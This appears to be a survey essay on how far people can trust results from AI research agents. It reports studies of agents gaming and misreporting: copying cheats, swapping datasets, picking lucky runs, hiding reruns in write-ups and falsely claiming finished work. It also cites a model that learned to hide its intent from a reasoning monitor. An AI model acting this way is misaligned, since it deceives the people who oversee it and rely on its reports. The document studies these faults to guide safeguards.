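A coordinator that rewards high scores could undo these precautions. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that reward hacking can steer tasks towards the agents that cheat, and that cheats can remain when a system combines several candidate solutions.

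The rates in ordinary research may be much lower, because Vaid used only programming problems, mostly with one model, and made the faulty test impossible to pass honestly. A research problem usually allows some honest progress, although an agent that has been stuck for days may be in a similar position. The rates also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. But in the experiments by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so it is too early to treat any one developer's models as safe.

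### Reports that claim more than the work shows

Overstating results is a separate problem from cheating, because an agent can cheat and admit it, or do honest work and exaggerate what it found. A better test can prevent some cheating, but it doesn't stop an agent from exaggerating its results.

Owen and Bye found that models both cheated and overstated their results when asked to invent a training method. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 repeated nearly identical training runs, which let random variation make a useless method look better. The transcripts show that both models recognised this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

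Both write-ups also described in detail methods that did little, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye point out that this was not directly untrue. A reviewer who checked each sentence might have found nothing wrong, because the problem was what the models left out. It is unclear how much of this was deliberate and how much was confusion.

Agents also say they have finished when they haven't. *FrontierChallenge* (Apodex Team, 2026) tested models on 97 scientific workflows, each of which required a complete set of results, such as code, tables and a report. When models from several developers ran in the Claude Code program, 849 of 970 attempts failed. In 641 of the failed attempts, the agent's final message claimed that the work was complete. Even if the agents also claimed completion in all 121 successful attempts, only about 16% of the claims would have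 been true.

This is weaker evidence of dishonesty than it seems. The grading was strict, and in many failed attempts the agent had done most of the work, so it could easily have overlooked a missing requirement. But anyone who supervises hundreds of agents by reading their final messages would be badly misled.

Automated review does not reliably catch unsupported claims. In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) sent 37 manuscripts from AI research systems to a panel of AI reviewers, which accepted ten. Three human experts then assessed each of the ten. In 59% of these assessments, the expert found fabricated or unsupported claims. The experts knew that AI had written the papers, and the systems mostly used models as old as GPT-4o, so the current rate could be much lower.

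The consequences depend on what people do with a report. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* contrasts two ways that research on making a new AI system safe could fail. The researchers might find no solution and know it, or they might accept a convincing but mistaken one and go ahead with the system.

### Faults that a finished paper hides

Some faults are almost impossible to find in a paper because they happen before it is written. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for such faults in two systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist. They invented a task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the models could not have seen it in training.

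In one experiment, researchers secretly made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong, so without cheating, even a perfect method should score no higher than about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist reported 97% or more in four of its 20 runs. In those four runs, it had replaced the supplied dataset with a smaller or artificial one, and its papers sometimes did not disclose this. It had not looked at the test labels during training.

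Luo and colleagues also tested how the systems choose which experiment to report. They gave each system five candidates, then reversed the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist then picked that candidate 49% of the time, up from 0% before the reversal, and Agent Laboratory picked it 10% of the time, up from 1%. Choosing by test score has the same effect as choosing lucky seeds, because the test no longer measures how the method would do on data that played no part in the choice.

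To find out what a reviewer needs to detect such faults, they had an AI model check research projects, half of which contained the fault being tested.

| Fault | Correct verdicts from the paper alone | Correct verdicts with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Letting test data into the training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misusing measures of success | 49.0% | 73.5% |
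| Reporting only what scored best on the test | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| **Overall** | **51.4%** | **74.0%** |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the paper alone was almost useless. A reader can find discarded experiments in the logs and leaked test data in the code, though the paper may show no sign of either. Luo and colleagues therefore want journals and conferences to require both logs and code.

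Even with the logs, the checker was far from reliable. It caught 78% of the faults but also raised a false alarm on 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a particular fault, only about 22% of the checker's warnings about that fault would be correct. The checking model is now old, so a current one might do better. But the experimenters planted some of the faults, and natural faults might be harder to spot. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite another test in which automated checkers with access to logs found nearly all planted failures in running the code, but fewer of the mismatches between the code and the paper.

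### Which safeguards help

Wen and colleagues recommend testing agents' methods on entirely new datasets. This is a good way to catch lucky results, because a method that won through a lucky random seed will usually lose its advantage when run again. It catches shortcuts only if the new data differ from the old in both their subject and how people made them. Chen and colleagues also tested methods with simulated conversations and larger models, and a trick that depends on one dataset is unlikely to work in both. Once agents see their scores on a new dataset, it is no longer a fresh test.

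Anthropic also calls for evaluations that agents cannot tamper with. This is worth doing because it would stop an agent from editing the scoring program or its test files. But agents that chose the most common answer, ran the code or selected lucky seeds did not have to alter anything, because even an accurate score measured the wrong thing.

Logs help with both cheating and overstatement if agents cannot change them. Wen and colleagues kept theirs outside the agents' workspaces so that no agent could delete them by accident. The transcripts from Epoch AI's test showed why the models had repeated their training runs. However, agents may not stay this candid in their written reasoning. Vaid cites an experiment in which developers trained a model using a monitor's verdicts on its reasoning. Under strong pressure to score well, the model kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid its intention.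 An automatic record of the experiments an agent ran and the files it opened is safer evidence because it does not depend on the agent's account.

None of these measures can establish whether a method answers the question the researchers had in mind, so someone has to inspect the method. Anyone who read the mathematics shortcut would see that it never used the teacher. A simple test that could help find such cases is to shuffle the teacher's labels and run the method again. If the score stays the same, the student learned nothing from the teacher. Some legitimate methods would also fail this test because they rely on what the student already knows, so a person would still have to judge each case.

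Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have needed to devise them. People also need to inspect only the few methods they intend to use, which are usually the highest-scoring ones, where shortcuts are most likely.

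## Whether people must understand a result before a field relies on it

A laboratory that plans to use only a few methods has time to inspect them, but a field that builds on everything agents produce has far more to read. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that checking a few weeks of their swarms' output would take seven months. They allow three working days for each of 53 papers and experimental programmes, or about 160 working days in all. Three days is short for a careful check of a full paper, so the total is probably higher.

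A 2013 study already found average delays of nine to eighteen months between submission and publication. But peer reviewers have always received work that its author had already checked, and with AI-generated results they may be the first people to check it. The research community can't make up for the missing check, because it has less time to review each result than the author does. A careful review takes an expert several hours, while a conference submission written entirely by machine costs about two dollars to produce, according to an estimate cited by Gusev and Bernal Neira.

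Requiring a person to sign off on every result does not guarantee that anyone understands it. When a paper took months of someone's work, a signature was decent evidence of understanding, because nobody could do the work without it. Suppose a university now lets researchers publish agents' papers if they sign a statement that they have checked them. One researcher spends 150 days checking 50 papers, while another skims 50 abstracts in an afternoon and signs them all. The signatures look identical, and if promotion depends on the number of papers, the second researcher will advance faster. Gusev and Bernal Neira expect such a system to fill with signatures for reviews that nobody did. It could be worse than having no sign-off, because readers would trust the signatures.

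So some results must either wait or go into use unread. Whether that is acceptable depends on what people think understanding is for.

### Understanding as the purpose of mathematics

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration on AI. One of them, Tao (2026), posted the text as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. More than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September.

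The medallists call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good sign of progress because it nearly always took new ideas, which other mathematicians then simplified over many years until students could learn them. A company that treats the problem as a benchmark can get the solution without developing and simplifying ideas in this way. The medallists also object to rushed announcements that leave no time to write up a proof properly, isolate its methods or credit earlier work. They still think AI could speed up genuine understanding.

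Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, gives the more detailed argument. He divides the solution of a problem into five stages:

1. Someone generates a proof.
2. People or programs verify it.
3. The author explains it clearly.
4. Other mathematicians digest it, accept it and use it in their own work.
5. Textbooks absorb it, usually in a more general form and with a better proof than the original.

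AI has sped up the first two stages far more than the others, so work piles up before the later stages. The online database of Erdős problems already contains dozens of AI-generated proofs. For many, no expert has volunteered to vouch for the argument, and some of the people who submitted the proofs say they are not qualified to. Tao proposes that authors publish a result only if they could give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would treat a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

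This standard has practical benefits. Tao points out that many applications become feasible only after mathematicians have fully digested a theory, and that AI systems learned from the textbooks this process produced. *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (2026) adds that splitting a proof into parts, and finding which axioms each part depends on, shows where someone could strengthen the result and which parts would work in other theories. For example, a theorem about smooth surfaces might need smoothness in only one step. A mathematician who knows this, and not just that the theorem is true, can try to replace that step and extend the theorem to rough surfaces. An agent could do the same analysis, though, so this is a better argument for studying proofs than for having people study them.

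Not all leading mathematicians agree that understanding comes first. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who want to understand in order to solve problems. He doesn't want to tell the second group, or himself, that their temperament is wrong. For someone at that end of the spectrum, a correct proof that nobody can follow is still an achievement.

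Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, makes a different objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He notes that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't digested. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. It is a good precedent for relying on work that other people understand, but a weaker one for work that nobody understands, because mathematicians wrote each part of the proof and presumably followed what they wrote.

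The other respondent, M. Levent Doğan, agrees with the medallists about understanding but thinks they don't criticise their own institutions enough. Universities and journals have rewarded people for producing papers for decades, and machines are now very efficient at it. Sanderson's (2026) proposal in *If math is more than proof* would address this by giving mathematicians academic credit for new and compelling "motivated explanations", much as they have received it for proofs of open problems.

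If universities did this, they would need to judge explanations by more than their readability. Tao warns that polished text can make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. In a paper written by a person, an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark often shows which steps are hard. Tao learned a great deal by struggling through Jean Bourgain's papers, which frustrated him badly when he was young.

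### A dispute that Lean did not settle

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, argue that a field needs expert readers even to decide what a machine has proved. They compare two announcements by OpenAI. When its model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, mathematicians published a digested version of the proof the same day, and other mathematicians accepted the result within weeks. On 1 August, OpenAI published ten more results, each with a complete Lean proof, but one was still in dispute four weeks later.

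That result is a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, the claim that certain infinite groups can be recovered from algebras built out of them. Within a day, a critique appeared claiming that OpenAI's groups failed one of the conjecture's conditions. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, and other readers found an apparent error in it. The critique may itself have been machine-written. Some people decided which side was right by asking language models.

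The formal statement includes the disputed condition, so the critique can be right about the Lean version only if a definition is faulty or Lean accepted an invalid step. Only a person who can read the definitions can rule out a faulty one, and Kallel and El Louadi measured how much reading this would take for all ten results.

| Part of OpenAI's August release | Size |
|---|---|
| Proofs that Lean checks | 20.6 MB |
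| Statements that a person must check | 55.6 KB |
| Definitions written specially for those statements | 218 |
| Lines in the disputed statement | 223 |

The proofs are 379 times as long as the statements, which run to 223 lines and would take perhaps an afternoon to read. But the agents wrote their own definitions of standard concepts instead of using those in Lean's shared library, which many people have examined. To check the disputed statement, a reader must know the theory of these algebras, read Lean fluently and be willing to spend days on another organisation's claim. Very few people meet all three conditions. OpenAI's records list the whole release as "agent-reviewed".

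Two announcements are too few to show that the lack of human readers caused the dispute, since the results also differ in subject and difficulty. The arithmetic behind the argument is more convincing. OpenAI reports computing costs below $2,000 per problem, so a million dollars would pay for at least 500 results. If the relevant speciality has 20 qualified readers who can each spare ten days a year, and each result takes four days to check, they can check 50 results a year. If computing costs halved, the same million dollars would pay for at least 1,000 results, but the readers could still check only 50.

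Kallel and El Louadi go further and argue that no machine could ever take over checking that a formal statement matches an informal question. To prove the match, a program would need a formal version of the question, and someone would then have to confirm that this version was right. This rules out a proof, but not an agent that reads the statement as an expert would and gives a fallible opinion. People can measure whether such opinions are good enough.

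### Alien science and training for legibility

In the Connes dispute, at least a few experts could work out what the agents had done. Anthropic's research agents are meant to find ideas that people might not have considered, and for now people can still interpret what the agents did and why. Anthropic worries that over time the ideas could become much harder to verify, or corrupted in ways that people don't notice, a possibility it calls "alien science".

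Rewarding only outcomes could unintentionally lead a field to rely on results that nobody understands. Overlap Density, one of the methods from the weak-to-strong study, selects training examples using four scores, each with a reason behind it. A successor might combine four hundred scores, with weights found by trial and error, and perform slightly better. If the reward depends only on performance, the successor would always earn more. Its improvement might come from a real discovery or a shortcut, and an inspector would find it very hard to tell which.

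One remedy is to train agents for legibility, which means rewarding them for work that a less capable reader can follow as well as for good results. The reward could be

*R* = *S* + λ*L*,

where *S* is the method's score, *L* measures how well a reader can follow it, and λ sets how much that matters. Suppose the opaque method has *S* = 0.97 and *L* = 0.2, and a clearer one has *S* = 0.90 and *L* = 0.8. The clearer method wins if λ is above about 0.12. Choosing λ therefore means choosing how much performance to give up for understanding. The cost would be nothing where a clear method does equally well, and could be large where no clear method exists.

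Measuring *L* is the hard part. If readers only rate how clear an explanation seems, agents will learn to write the smooth text that Tao warns about. Testing the readers would be safer, for example by asking them to predict what the method will do on new cases or to find a planted mistake in the explanation. Even then, agents might leave out whatever the readers are not tested on, much as the model trained on a monitor's verdicts learned to hide its intention.

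Legibility training need not remove ideas that people would not find, because an idea can be hard to find but easy to follow. Nobody had found a unit distance counterexample in eighty years, but mathematicians understood it quickly once they had it. Legibility training would count against ideas that stay obscure after a good explanation, and those are the most dangerous to use before anyone understands them.

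### Trust based on measured error rates

Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a field should measure how often the claims that agents accept are wrong, and trust each kind of claim accordingly, rather than generally require people to understand a result before using it. Experts would check a random sample of these claims, publish the error rate, and repeat the audit whenever the models changed. Factories use the same method for products they can't inspect one by one. If agents judged a kind of claim at least as well as people do, the field could stop requiring a person to read each one, but it would restore the requirement if a later audit went badly.

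Suppose experts check 300 randomly chosen claims and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, and at higher rates it would be smaller. So the experts can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, a sample of *n* claims with no errors gives an upper limit of roughly 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 claims. If the experts found three errors among the 300, the upper limit would be about 2.6%.

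The sample size hardly depends on the total number of claims. At an hour per claim, 300 claims take one person about two months, whether the agents produced ten thousand or ten million. Sampling saves much less work on a small project. If each of Gusev and Bernal Neira's 45 papers makes 25 claims, a sample of 300 would cover more than a quarter of the claims.

The result applies only to the model the experts audited and the kind of claim they sampled. A clean audit of optimisation theorems would be little evidence about claims in chemistry, or about the next model's theorems. The result also holds only if the auditors notice every error. In the trials described earlier, human reviewers found only about 30% of the errors that experimenters had planted. If auditors did no better, a clean sample of 300 would show only that the error rate was below about 3.3%. Auditors with more time and access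 to the code should find more, but confirming this would require planting errors in the sample.

Errors also accumulate when results build on one another, as they do within a Kosmos report. Even at a 1% error rate, a result that depends on 100 independent claims has a 63% chance that at least one of them is wrong. Some of these errors may not matter, but an error rate that is acceptable for a single claim may be too high for a result that depends on many.

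Comparing agents with people also requires an audit of work that people have reviewed, and fields rarely carry out such audits. The comparison might well favour the agents. That would be a good reason to stop insisting on human review for many ordinary results, though it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the purpose of mathematics is to understand it.

Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest releasing results even before such audits exist, with a label on each claim that shows whether a machine has checked it, agents have reviewed it, an audit has sampled it or a person has reviewed it. People could write explanations later for the results that someone needs to understand. Labeling claims this way would be more honest than signing an unread paper, and readers could decide how much risk to take. But people could also build on released claims that later turn out to be wrong, so any work that depends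 on a claim would have to carry that claim's label too.

### When a correct result is dangerous

Checking whether results are correct can't identify those that are harmful because they are correct. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a drug-discovery model that normally avoided toxic molecules. When researchers reversed that setting, it proposed tens of thousands of candidate poisons in under six hours, including known nerve agents. If agents both run and review the research, nobody considers whether to release such a result unless someone adds that step. Random sampling can't replace this step, because if one claim in 10,000 is dangerous, a sample of 300 has only about a 3% chance of containing one.

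This is one reason Gusev and Bernal Neira don't want people to hand everything over to AI systems. They distinguish keeping up with these systems from staying in control of them. No chess player can follow the best chess programs, but people still decide what to do with them. In research, they think control requires people who can set a run's goals and stop it, and enough people who know the field deeply to audit samples and notice when an error has spread through the literature.

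Like Tao, Gusev and Bernal Neira treat understanding as a condition of control, but they ask people to understand the field rather than each result. This is a more realistic demand, but a laboratory that counts results per dollar would spend its money on computing and train fewer people. Gusev and Bernal Neira want it to train more, though they admit they can't yet say what those people will do.

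They don't think anyone can control how fast agents produce results, because anyone with access to a current model can start a run. They look for other places to intervene:

- Developers can refuse dangerous requests to their most capable models.
- Governments and suppliers can restrict access to hazardous materials and laboratory equipment.
- The few companies that can supply enough computing for the largest runs can limit who gets it.
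- Regulators, engineers and journals can decline to rely on a result that nobody understands.

All of these measures have gaps. For example, anyone who runs a model with published weights can remove its safeguards, and a company that waits to understand a result may lose to a competitor that doesn't wait. Gusev and Bernal Neira say they don't know how to build guardrails that hold.

The case for waiting until people understand a result is strongest in AI research itself. If agents help to build the next model, and that model does even more of the work on its successor, a mistake that nobody understood could affect every later version before anyone found it. An unread change to how a company trains its models goes straight into use, whereas an unread theorem about heat reservoirs can stay in an archive at little risk. Gusev and Bernal Neira's experiment shows how easily researchers can fall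 behind agents in a field they know well, though it can't show how likely such a loop in AI research is.

### Institutions designed for agents

Other researchers think that neither individual understanding nor audits will be enough while agents work under rules made for people. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) points out that science relies on slow production, lasting reputations and reviewers who think partly independently. Agents work fast and make the same errors, and an operator can replace an agent that has a bad record with a fresh copy.

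One of Törnberg's proposals would make reviewing a condition of publishing. Operators of the agents would earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them on submissions. If every paper needs three reviews, an operator that submits 45 papers would first have to supply 135. This would stop people from adding to the queue without helping to clear it. But operators would surely have agents write the reviews, so there would be more agent reviews while expert human attention stayed as scarce as before. Törnberg acknowledges that credits could encourage superficial reviews, and suggests reviewing the reviews.

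He would also let journals accept any sound result and decide separately how much attention it deserves. Journals combined the two decisions partly because they had limited space. Publication would become provisional, and the record would link each correction to later work that depends on the corrected claim. Readers could then see at once when a theorem relies on a claim found to be wrong, which would help with errors in long chains of results.

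*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a system that already runs on related principles. It has about ten thousand agents, including a few hundred "principal investigators" that each direct a group. One person, called the mayor, controls a pool of computing power and announces a topic and a budget. The investigators then decide whether to propose a project. Three AI judges score the proposals for method, value and boldness, and the highest-scoring ones get computing time. Agents that act as sceptics can win funding to test other groups' results, but never exchange messages with the agents they check.

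The mayor asked only for better ways to train language models. The agents converged on growing a large model out of a smaller trained one. One group reported a gain but wasn't sure whether it had to count the computing used to train the small model. Another group rebuilt the experiment with that computing included and found that the method reached the same quality with about 30% less computing in total. Other groups tested the claim independently of one another and did not all agree, so the mayor has funded more work to settle it.

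The disagreement is encouraging because it suggests that the system can produce independent checks that nobody requested. However, no outside reviewer has yet assessed the papers, and Asaria and colleagues haven't compared their system with an ordinary swarm with the same budget. The judges may also penalize unusual ideas. The boldness judge scored about twelve points lower than the other judges on a 100-point scale, either because few proposals were bold or because it was too harsh.

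Some evidence suggests that enforced rules work better than instructions. Asaria and colleagues cite an experiment with simulated markets in which enforced rules cut severe collusion between agents from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while telling them not to collude made no reliable difference. Research is very different from a simulated market, but telling agents to check their work carefully may be similarly weak.

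### Who answers for a result that nobody has read

Existing rules still place responsibility on people. Journals require a human author who answers for the work. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, supply formal proofs where feasible and credit the sources of ideas. It also says that credit and responsibility belong to humans, not automated systems. The Fields medallist Peter Scholze, who supports the declaration, said that "the goal of mathematical research is human understanding of mathematics" (Universiteit Leiden, 2026).

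Such rules depend on honesty, because nobody can reliably tell afterwards whether a person or an AI produced a theorem. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that rewording text defeats both watermarks and detectors, and that detectors falsely flag the work of people writing in a second language more often than that of others. But in thirteen experiments, people who disclosed using AI were trusted less than people who said nothing. A journal that wants accurate disclosure would therefore have to stop treating it as an admission of guilt and ask what checks the authors carried out.

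Rules about whether reviewers can use language models may matter less than people expect. One large conference randomly assigned papers to reviewers who were allowed to use the models or to reviewers who were not. The scores and decisions were nearly the same, but that doesn't show whether either group caught the papers' errors.

OpenAI has responded to the criticism by setting up a group of mathematicians, hosted at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, to advise it on how to assess and communicate new results. The group will also help coordinate the release of solutions to more than 100 further open problems. This could prevent some of the haste that the medallists complained about, but the group's role is only advisory, and it covers one company in one field.

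*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) argues that mathematicians have a stronger option because they can withhold acceptance. Even after a computer's certificate settles whether a statement is true, the community still decides whether to accept it as mathematics. This gives mathematicians some power over a company that wants their recognition, but none over an engineer who only wants to use the theorem.

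In that engineer's case, someone has to be responsible for the decision to use the result. Gusev and Bernal Neira object that a responsible person who can't check a claim provides "a signature rather than a safeguard". Such a person can't ensure that the claim is correct, but can still control the risk of relying on it. Suppose a carmaker wants to shorten the safety margin in its brakes based on a calculation that only agents have reviewed. If the company must pay for any accidents, it has a reason to commission an audit, test the brakes on a track or keep the old margin until someone understands the calculation. Törnberg also wants every agent's work to be traceable to an identifiable person or organisation, with records of what the agent did and which model it used. Without such records, an injured driver might never find out that no person had read the calculation.
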